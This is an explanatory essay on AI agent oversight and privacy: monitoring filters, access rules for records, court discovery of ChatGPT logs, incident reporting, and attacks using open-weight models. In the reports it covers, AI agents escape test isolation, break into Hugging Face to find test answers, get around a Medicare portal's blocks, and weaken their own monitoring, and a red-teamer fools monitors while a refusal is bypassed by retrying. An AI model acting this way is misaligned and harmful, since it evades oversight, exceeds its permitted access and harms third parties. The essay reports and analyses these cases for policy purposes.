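Sampling can thus reveal a common fault but will probably miss a rare one. It is also an inefficient way to look for harm. In the example of a million calls with 10 harmful ones, reviewers would read 10,000 calls and have less than a 10% chance of finding any harmful ones. With the filter that has a 1.2% error rate, they would read about 12,000 calls, including all 10 harmful ones.

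Random samples are better for testing the filter itself. Its operator knows which calls it flagged but not how many harmful calls it missed, which can be estimated from a random sample of allowed calls. If reviewers examine 3,000 allowed calls and find no harm, the harmful share is probably below 0.1%. That could still mean up to 1,000 harmful calls per million allowed, so the result is evidence only against common failures.

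A 1% sample of calls can show reviewers activity from far more than 1% of users. If an agent makes 1,000 calls a month for someone, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. Sampling 1% of users instead would leave the other 99% unreviewed but expose a whole month of activity for those selected. Sampling single calls and removing names is usually less intrusive, but it can't reveal a violation that takes several steps.

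### Limiting agents instead of watching them

Some people object that monitoring is the wrong approach and that it would be better to limit the harm agents can do. One way is to run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can use only certain files, programs and network connections. If the sandbox blocks access to the user's bank, for example, nobody needs to monitor the agent's behavior there.

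This objection is largely right about privacy. Enforcing a spending limit requires only the price, and some limits even reduce what other companies learn. The survey that describes Agent-Sentry also covers a "dual-firewall" design. This design converts incoming messages from other agents into a fixed format to keep out manipulative text, and removes outgoing details that the task doesn't require. In hundreds of simulated attacks, it substantially reduced successful attacks on both privacy and security, and the agents still did their work.

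According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), sandboxes can stop malicious code, file tampering and unauthorised network traffic, but they don't enforce spending limits or lists of approved recipients. They also let through permitted kinds of request that have harmful details. For example, if an airline's booking system is on the list of allowed connections, the sandbox doesn't distinguish an order for a $900 seat from one for a $200 seat.

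A rule checked before each call can close that gap. Such a rule is itself a limit, so the two approaches overlap more than the objection suggests. Harm that nobody wrote a rule for remains. Srikumar and Nguyen answer the objection by saying that limits alone "assume you can predict failures", and that monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicted. This is a fair point, but filters have the same weakness, since they also look for what their designers had in mind. The point justifies some broader monitoring of agents with wide powers, though such monitoring would find little in an agent that can only read a calendar.

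### When the monitor fails

Companies say a good deal about their monitoring, but outsiders have had few chances to test it. The evaluation organisation METR has examined Anthropic's monitoring twice, both times focusing mainly on how Anthropic monitors the agents it uses internally rather than how it monitors its customers.

In the earlier test, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read his or her notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for the models of the time to beat the monitors, because a monitor can read those models' written reasoning.

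A live filter can scan this reasoning for signs of a plan to deceive while the agent is producing it, and discard the rest without storing it. The filter will still miss a plan that the agent doesn't write down.

METR's second judgement was less favourable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes both monitoring after the fact and software that blocks actions, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than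 the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

Agents have also sometimes weakened their own monitoring. A check should therefore run where the agent can't change the check's settings, and the operator needs to notice if it stops working. Failures can go undetected for a long time even without interference. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the report, says Anthropic disclosed a classifier gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

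A filter that keeps no user data can still count the calls it checks and the alarms it raises, and its operator can regularly send it harmful test calls to see whether it stops them. A sudden fall in the counts, or a test call that gets through, would reveal a broken filter without exposing anything about users. These checks would not reveal that the filter misses a kind of harm nobody had thought to test.

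## Who may see the records, and on what grounds

When a filter lets a harmful action through, somebody has to open the records to find out what happened. Software can enforce rules about who may do this, how much they may see and what reason they must give. But legislators, courts and companies write those rules, and courts can override a company's promises to its users.

### How much detail, and how many records

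Chan and colleagues describe access by how much detail a party sees and how many records it can get. Aggregate access gives only totals, de-identified access shows individual records without identifying the user, and identifiable access also identifies the user. A party may get particular records for which it has given a compelling reason, the results of approved searches, or all the records.

Access to records without names can be more intrusive than access to records with them. A regulator who reads the record of one named person's purchase learns less than a researcher with a de-identified copy of every conversation, because many people describe their job, town and illness in enough detail to be recognisable.

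Chan and colleagues think each party should get the least detail and the fewest records that its legitimate purpose requires. They don't work out who should get what, but their principle suggests something like this:

| Party | Purpose | Detail | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Checking their agent or claiming a refund | Identifiable | All their own records |
| Harmed third party | Proving what an agent did and finding someone to sue | De-identified, with a name only after an independent decision | Records of the harmful action |
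| Auditor | Testing whether a company follows its rules | De-identified, or only the result of a private check | Approved searches or a random sample |
| Regulator | Following trends | Aggregate | Totals for all users |
| Regulator or police | Investigating a particular case | Identifiable | Named accounts for a stated period |

Even the user's own log contains other people's data, such as a friend's messages about a shared trip, so a copy may need some passages removed. The hotel with the forty false bookings needs the booking records and a way to deliver a legal claim. An intermediary could forward the claim without telling the hotel the recipient's name.

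Some regulators have standing access to identifiable records. Chan and colleagues cite the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects personal information on traders above a certain size so it can combine their accounts at different brokers. The size of the trades, rather than suspicion of the trader, justifies this. A similar rule might suit agents that move very large sums, but a threshold low enough to include ordinary shopping would produce a register of what everybody buys.

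Totals are enough for many public purposes. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan suggests combining anonymised data from different companies to look for signs of large-scale failures, such as one malicious web page hijacking many businesses' agents. He compares this to the work of the US council that watches for risks across the financial system. A regulator who spotted such a failure would need to request particular records to explain it.

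### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will require logs from some agents, but the duty doesn't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 12* quotes the rule, under which high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Deployers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*.

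Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products or their safety components.

High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. Booking flights isn't one of them, so even in 2028 the Act won't oblige the agency to log its order for the business-class seat. The rules will be more useful to a job applicant rejected by an employer's agent.

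Authorities can request the logs of high-risk systems if they give reasons. The amending regulation also makes the EU's AI Office responsible for many systems built by the same developer as their underlying model. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the Office can demand information and inspect premises only within set limits, which it can't avoid by relying on a more general power. If the same company is also under investigation as a very large online platform, officials may reuse information from one case in the other only if the company agrees. This rule doesn't require consent from users whose records may be in the file.

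Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect personal data only for specific, stated purposes and may not use the data in ways incompatible with them. It must also delete or anonymise the data once those purposes no longer require it. A deployer that keeps purchase records to settle disputes therefore can't simply turn them into advertising profiles. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so the deployer has to justify its own, for example by pointing to how long customers have to complain.

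The AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, and the GDPR limits what they may keep beyond that. But the GDPR lets companies keep data they need for legal claims and disclose data when European or national law requires it. It also doesn't cover police investigations, which have their own EU rules, or national security. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom, which has its own version of the GDPR, exempts its intelligence agencies from many rules on AI. Access rules for ordinary investigators would do little to restrain an agency that can get the same records under a different law.

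### How American police, agencies and litigants get records

The United States has no general federal law that limits how long companies keep personal data, so the amount available depends largely on company policy. Some requesters can get this data more easily than others.

US police usually rely on the Stored Communications Act of 1986 to get records from service providers. With a subpoena, which doesn't require a judge's approval, they can get basic account details such as a name, a payment method and login times. For most other records that don't include the contents of messages, they need a court order based on specific facts. To read stored messages, they generally need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.

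Congress wrote this law with email in mind, and it isn't clear where some of an agent's records fit into these categories. Jeong and colleagues reconstructed much of what users had asked from lists of the websites an agent visited, though such lists may look like harmless metadata.

Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents without asking a judge first. If a company refuses, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand. The company decides whether to resist, and the user may never know about the request.

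The two sides in a lawsuit can obtain each other's records through discovery. The records must be relevant, and the burden of producing them must be proportionate to the needs of the case. Nobody has to suspect the people in the records of wrongdoing. Millions of ChatGPT users' conversations became evidence this way in a dispute about newspaper articles.

### Twenty million chats in a copyright case

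The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training AI models on its articles. Users' chats were relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT was reproducing the newspaper's work. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted by TechRound.

OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. Lightcap (2025), in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, explains that the order suspended this for users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and for many businesses using OpenAI's API. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans. It also had no effect on businesses with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or answers. Not storing data therefore protected customers much better than a promise to delete it later.

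OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. It still kept some data from April to September 2025 because the newspaper wanted it. The data was in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. As of October, OpenAI had not given it to the newspaper or the court.

The newspapers also obtained other chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. All of them predate the preservation order, so the order did not create this evidence. OpenAI appealed, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the demand in January 2026. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

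OpenAI had offered to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that the court rejected this offer. It would have exposed far fewer chats, but the newspapers would have had to trust OpenAI to search properly. Private computation could have offered a compromise, in which both sides approved a program that released only the passages matching the articles.

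The trust problem has since worsened. In July, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports their claim that OpenAI had assembled about 78 million anonymised chats before the lawsuit to measure possible infringement internally. The newspapers also complain that OpenAI redacted the sample of 20 million chats so heavily that it was unusable. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026), OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the newspapers of invading the privacy of people unconnected with the case. It formally opposed the request in August, according to Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

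Users have a real interest in privacy, even if the argument is also convenient for a defendant that would prefer to reveal less. They typed their questions to get answers, and now other companies' lawyers can study the conversations. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, blames the amount of data that OpenAI collected and kept. He is largely right, although users still need some records to settle disputes.

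People would probably find even more new uses for an agent's log than for a chat history. A divorcing spouse, an insurer or a tax office might want its record of purchases, journeys and negotiations, even if the deployer kept the log only for refund disputes.

### From a request to a deletion date

If a consumer ombudsman wants to open the agency's records of the disputed flight, several safeguards can keep the search narrow, but each can fail in its own way.

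#### The request and the decision

The ombudsman submits a written request naming the complaint, the booking, the fields needed and the reason for each. For example, the ombudsman might ask for the cabin, price limit and cancellation terms in the messages about one trip to Lisbon, but not for the traveller's other bookings. If the request were for "all records relevant to consumer protection", the person deciding couldn't check whether each record was needed. Standard forms that require these details help, but an investigator can still invent a plausible complaint, so the request should include some evidence that the complaint exists.

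Someone independent of the ombudsman and the agency then decides on the request. This could be a judge or, as Chan and colleagues suggest, another outside adjudicator. The decision should state which records the ombudsman may open and forbid any other use of them. An adjudicator who hears only from the requester, depends on the requester for funding or approves nearly everything provides little protection. A lawyer representing absent users could argue for a narrower search.

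Independent review doesn't guarantee narrow access to records. In the New York Times case, one judge weighed users' privacy against the value of the evidence and another reviewed the decision, and the newspapers still received millions of full conversations rather than just the results of searching them. The judges applied the standard for relevant evidence, which is broader than the standard for searching a criminal suspect.

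#### Decryption by three of five key holders

If the agency can decrypt the records alone, an employee or a thief may be able to bypass the decision about who may see them. Encryption can enforce that decision by requiring several people to cooperate to decrypt the records. Adi Shamir published a simple method for this, called secret sharing, in 1979.

Suppose the decryption key is the number 42, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The system chooses two random numbers, here 17 and 5, and uses them in a formula:

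f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x² (mod 101)

"Mod 101" means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The five holders receive the values of f(1) to f(5):

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| 1. Deployer | 64 |
| 2. Court | 96 |
| 3. Data protection authority | 37 |
| 4. Consumer organisation | 89 |
| 5. Independent auditor | 50 |

Any three points on such a curve determine the whole curve, including its value at x = 0, which is the key. Holders 1, 2 and 3 would calculate:

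key = 3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37 = −59, which equals 42 (mod 101)

Two holders together learn nothing about the key. For every number from 0 to 100, exactly one curve of this kind passes through their two points and has that number as its key, so all 101 keys remain equally likely. A real key is far longer, but the method is the same.

If each holder had an independent 5% chance of being dishonest or hacked, the chance that at least three of the five were compromised would be about 0.12%. If each were independently available 90% of the time, at least three would be available 99.1% of the time. Requiring all five would reduce this to 59%.

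The holders may not be independent, though. If one government can compel the court, the data protection authority and the auditor, it controls enough shares to open the records. Spreading the holders across institutions, and possibly countries, makes this harder. Three holders can also block every investigation by refusing to take part.

Once three holders have assembled the key, anyone with a copy of it can decrypt everything it protects. In a better design, each record has its own random key, which is encrypted so that only three holders together can recover it. Each holder performs part of the decryption without revealing their share, so the main key never exists in one place. None of this helps if the agency keeps another readable copy of its records, and the agency has to see some of the data to make the booking.

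#### A record of each opening

The key holders could refuse to take part until the request appears in a public, tamper-evident log. The entry would give the date, the requesting body, the legal ground and the number of records and people concerned, but would not name those people. Journalists could then notice if the ombudsman opened 40 records one year and 40,000 the next.

The log doesn't record any access that bypasses the key holders, for example through a readable copy or a stolen computer. It also can't show whether the stated ground was true, so an inspector needs to see the original requests and a sample of the results. Very detailed entries can also expose people. If an entry mentions a medical complaint in a village of 200 people, residents may be able to guess who made it.

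When somebody opens a person's records, the system should also notify that person and explain how to challenge the decision. In the flight dispute, the user asked for the investigation, so the system can notify them at once. Notifying a suspected scammer immediately could lead them to destroy evidence, so some notices have to wait. Such a delay needs an end date and a new independent decision for each extension, or it can easily become permanent. A notice may also never reach the person, for example because it went to an old email address.

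#### Deletion dates

Every record needs a deletion date, and so does every copy, including backups. If the agency deletes the booking after a year but the ombudsman keeps a copy forever, the agency's deletion has little effect. Tamper-evident logs can support deletion if the content is stored outside the log.

A court order in a lawsuit can override these deletion dates, as the OpenAI order did. A narrower hold would preserve only the records of the disputed booking and let the others expire. This works for a flight because the parties know which booking they disagree about, but it works less well when, as in the newspapers' case, nobody knows in advance which conversations contain the evidence. Not storing sensitive records that have no clear use is therefore safer than setting a date to delete them.

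### Reporting incidents without reporting users

An investigator can request records only after learning that something happened. OpenAI's agents caused two serious incidents in the summer of 2026. In both cases, outsiders needed to know what the company had done, but they didn't need its users' chats because the agents were running in the company's own tests.

#### The escape that reached Hugging Face

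In July, OpenAI was testing models on computer security problems in environments that were supposed to be isolated. Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* (2026) describes how the agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal OpenAI system, reached the internet and shared their methods with other agents. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and searched its live database for the answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of servers and saw a limited amount of private data.

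OpenAI disclosed the breach the same month, so a legal deadline might not have brought the news much sooner. A duty to report earlier failures could have made more difference. According to Privacy International, later investigations found there had been warning signs inside OpenAI. If the company had been required to report any test agent that got past its network restrictions, even if it did no damage, a regulator could have asked whether similar tests were safe to continue. This would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised the signs and the regulator had acted quickly.

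The duty to report would also have to be fairly narrow. Test agents often behave strangely, and a regulator who received a report each time would struggle to find the serious ones. A workable rule might cover agents that leave their permitted network, enter another organisation's system without permission or disable their monitoring.

#### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent in another internal test had the task of researching medical spending. When an Australian government portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, blocked its requests, it found a way around the restrictions. It read public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from documents released to parliament:

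| Australian date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
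| 19 September | The prime minister's office and several security bodies have learned of it | 92 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public report security flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay after its discovery to "validating and investigating the facts". *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) notes that the Australian government's systems had also missed the breach.

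If the law had required a first notice within three days of discovery, the government would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. OpenAI could have sent the details later. A designated reporting office would probably have saved several more days, because the message sat in a public mailbox and then took over a week to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for 54 days, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay. It found the breach through a review covering billions of test and training runs. To detect a breach sooner, a company would have to check its test agents' logs promptly for contact with outside systems. These checks can be strict without affecting anyone's privacy much, as long as the tests don't use customers' data.

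Ordinary data breach laws fit this case badly. The GDPR, for instance, gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about many breaches of personal data that it holds. The portal held national totals rather than personal data, and its operator didn't know about the break-in, though the company whose agent had caused it did. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they currently decide whether to notify, and said they would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

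Australia has not yet created that duty. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory reporting and accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. However, the relevant recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no rule or start date. The government plans to introduce a law in 2027.

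The review also asked for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Laws against hacking often require intent. In the United Kingdom, for example, a person commits an offence by intentionally gaining access they know is unauthorised. This test is hard to apply to a company whose agent broke in unexpectedly. With a failure-to-prevent offence, a court could instead ask whether the company took reasonable precautions, using its test plans, warnings and monitoring records as evidence.

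A useful incident report could be short. It would state when the agent acted, which systems it reached, what data it saw or changed, which safeguard failed, whether the company had stopped the agent, and which records the company was preserving. If the agent belonged to a customer, the report could give a case number instead of the customer's name, which would require a separate request. The affected organisation should get the technical details before the public does, so that it has time to fix the weakness.

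### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Incident reports depend on companies finding their own failures and describing them honestly. An outside evaluator with access to internal systems can check whether they do. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its August risk report, but it can't veto reports by these staff. It can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

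OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The main benefit of both arrangements is that an evaluator can examine the company's conduct, including how staff responded to a warning, whether a monitor was running, and what the company left out of a public report. An evaluator could have questioned the second Medicare delay, between discovery and notification, while it was happening. The first delay would have been harder to catch because a few people can't read billions of test runs. They would have had to use the company's search tools or build their own.

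None of this normally requires access to users' conversations. "Employee-like" access doesn't determine how much of them METR can see, because a careful company also keeps most of its employees away from customer data. If an evaluator needs to know how customers' agents behave, it should first try totals or private checks. Any request it makes for identifiable records should be decided by the same independent process as anyone else's.

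Anthropic likens the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily access better than their authority. Bank examiners work for a public body with legal powers, and a bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes their findings. The AI evaluators depend on voluntary agreements with the companies.

### The bills before Congress

A law could make such access compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

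Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both mainly concern what developers build and how safe it is. Because a model has few or no outside users before release, a decision at that stage can rely on test results and the developer's plans, and the government has little reason to ask for users' chats. But such a decision also reveals little about what agents do once people use them.

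The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the companies could no longer choose their evaluators or send them away. This would check the companies' conduct more strongly than the voluntary agreements do, but it would also put officials close to users' records. The Act would need to bar these evaluators from opening identifiable conversations without an independent decision, and from passing on what they see to police or immigration authorities for unrelated purposes.

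The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position would then have a clearer claim for damages. But both sides would also have a reason to want detailed logs, and could demand each other's through discovery. If the agent that caused the harm was working for a customer, its log would contain that customer's instructions, so the court would need to limit the search to the incident. Even if Congress passed the draft, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

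## Agents outside the system, and the case for wider monitoring

Access rules apply only to records that somebody keeps. A person who wants to do harm can download a model, remove its safeguards and run it as an agent on their own hardware without joining any oversight scheme. No deployer sees what that agent does, so nobody can filter its actions, trace its identifier or open its log. This is the hardest objection to oversight based on limited records, because a system that malicious people can avoid may collect data mainly about people who did nothing wrong. Some people conclude that such oversight is pointless, while others conclude that it has to cover everyone.

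### Downloadable models and the attacks of 2026

Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees real benefits in such models, because an organisation can run one without sending data to the provider, and the provider can't withdraw it. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer also can't monitor misuse, ban a user or recall copies, and that users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI got round the refusal by trying again a few times.

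AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on a different measure, so the gap may not be shrinking steadily. AISI regards the delay as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

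Open models are already good enough for some attacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) evaluates Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the full attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model's safeguards did not hinder it.

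Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in a security company's November test, two open-weight models matched or beat five closed ones at finding weaknesses planted in web applications. The cheaper of the two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, found 93% of them at $0.81 each, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85 per weakness. The test used the company's own attack software and included no models from Anthropic, so it doesn't show that open-weight models have caught up. But an attacker who only needs an ordinary weakness may have little reason to pay for a better model.

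Attackers are using these models. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen the increase in attacks since September. Attackers combine agent software originally built for security testing, most often ARTEX, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a count of 8,105 machines running such software, some of which may belong to legitimate testers. Hostile states are involved too. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* describes Russian hackers retraining open models. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports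 that the FBI warned on 5 December of AI-enabled campaigns against US government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October.

Some of these attackers can still be detected or blocked. Someone who buys resold access still sends requests to a commercial model, and its provider can look for stolen or shared accounts and close them. An agent on a private machine still has to contact its victim, who may detect it. The NCSC says the current attacks are noisy and easy to detect, exploit no new kinds of weakness, and are nearly all preventable with good security practice. It also warns that future tools may be stealthier.

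### Watching the computers

Chan and colleagues look for companies that an agent depends on even when it has no deployer. One is the compute provider, which rents out the hardware. A very large deployment uses enough chips and electricity for the provider to notice. If the provider can tell that the customer is running agents, it can ask for proof that the agents have identifiers or keep logs. The customer could provide an attestation that the logging software is running, without handing over the logs.

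The best open models need a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, which take up 1.5 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. That would fill about 19 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and few people own that many. But Hu and Rong (2026) point out in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that a Mac Mini can run a compressed model with 27 billion parameters, which needs about 13.5 gigabytes, and that no compute provider would know. They expect capable models to run on ever smaller machines.

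Attackers also don't need 19 chips to themselves, because many customers can share a hosted model. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network, using 100 million tokens, would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developer's advertised prices. A thousand attempts would cost about $1,200, which a small business might spend on AI for ordinary reasons. Providers would miss attacks of this size if they examined only huge customers, and examining everyone who spends $1,200 would mean examining a large part of the economy.

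Chan and colleagues recognise this danger. A handful of companies dominates the market, so watching all their customers would amount to "monitoring much of society", and providers might protect the collected information badly. How intrusive monitoring is depends on what providers look at. They already know from their bills who rents a thousand chips, so requiring them to verify those customers' identities would add little intrusion. That requirement is reasonable for deployments large enough to flood a market or a public debate with agents. Reading what every customer computes would be far more intrusive and would still miss an agent running on a Mac Mini.

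### Services as gatekeepers

An agent that acts online also relies on services that other people run. Banks and laboratory suppliers could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer. Each company would see only the requests it receives, so nobody would have to build a central record.

Agents can get round such a rule by posing as people on the ordinary website. Services can respond with tests that exclude software, though these get harder to design as agents improve, or demand identity documents, which criminals can forge or steal. Chan and colleagues expect many users to prefer the official interface anyway because it is more convenient. That is plausible for shoppers, but it doesn't help against a hacker who uses a leaked password to get in without permission.

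The rule could also hurt honest people who run their own agents. If useful services accept only certified deployers, users have to agree to those deployers' terms, however much data the deployers collect. Chan and colleagues mention users who need an agent that works in a language the certified deployers support poorly. Someone who runs an agent at home to keep medical questions private would face pressure to give up that privacy.

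#### Free certificates

One remedy follows the example of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free website certificates. The website's software proves that it controls the address, for instance by placing a file there that Let's Encrypt specifies, and receives a certificate. An independent agent could similarly prove that it holds a certain key and get an identifier without going through a large deployer. Chan and colleagues think such a system would need financial and technical support for open-source software.

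This would largely keep honest users from being shut out, but it would do little to stop malicious ones. Fraudulent websites can get free certificates too, because a certificate shows who controls an address, not whether they are honest. A blocked agent could also return with a new certificate within seconds, unless services gave newcomers low limits or asked for a personhood credential.

#### Requirements for high-risk services only

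Another remedy is to require identifiers only where an agent could do severe damage, such as on scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. Chan and colleagues also suggest prioritizing business uses over personal ones, perhaps with requirements only for companies above a certain size.

This is the most convincing of the proposals. It doesn't affect most everyday errands, and it works even if the agent runs on private hardware, because software can't produce a dangerous substance unless someone supplies the materials or equipment. The list of high-risk services could grow to include ordinary shopping, so each addition should need its own justification. The approach also does little against hacking, since a break-in can start at a forgotten web interface that nobody would have thought to list.

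#### Liability benefits

A government could also leave identifiers and logs voluntary but consider them when a self-hosted agent causes harm. Chan and colleagues compare this to American health privacy law, under which good practice can reduce a company's fines. Suppose a shop's own agent sends 500 customers a false bill. If the shop kept a usable log and stopped the agent quickly, a regulator could reduce the fine.

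The benefit should apply to fines rather than compensation, or the customers would pay for the shop's reward. It also needs an enforced standard, since a company could otherwise get a discount for a log that records nothing useful. It only influences people who expect to be found and have something to lose, so an anonymous attacker in another country has no reason to care. Chan and colleagues accept that voluntary standards may reveal nothing about malicious use, but expect to learn from them which measures are worth requiring later.

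### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

If a determined attacker can evade all of these measures, one response is to monitor everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but a "black ball" would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. His main example is a hypothetical world where nuclear weapons are easy to make from common materials, so any small group could destroy a city.

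The part of the argument that bears on surveillance goes roughly like this:

1. Technology may at some point let small groups cause devastation, which Bostrom defines as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade.
2. Human motives vary so much that some people would do it, even if it brought them no benefit.
3. Society can't reliably prevent the technology from spreading, or change everyone's motives.
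4. Punishment afterwards is too late, so the authorities have to stop every attempt in advance.
5. They can't tell beforehand who will try, so they have to be able to watch everyone.

Bostrom imagines an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officials intervene when it detects a threat. He argues that because the hypothesis might be true, there is some reason to develop the capacity for very effective policing, though other considerations might outweigh that reason. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that anyone should build this system now.

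A simple calculation supports the fourth step. Suppose that 100 million people could use such a technology and that one in 10 million tries each year, which makes ten attempts a year. If the police stop each attempt with a probability of 99%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10% a year, and about 63% over a decade. Reducing the yearly risk to 1% would require stopping 99.9% of attempts. Ordinary policing stops far fewer than that, which is why Bostrom considers such drastic measures.

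#### Error and abuse

Such surveillance would have the same false-alarm problem as live filters, but the consequences would be worse because officials might detain or search the people it flagged. If it wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the 100 million people each year, 100,000 innocent people would come under suspicion alongside the ten real attackers. Better technology could reduce the errors, but nobody could properly test the system against attacks that had never happened.

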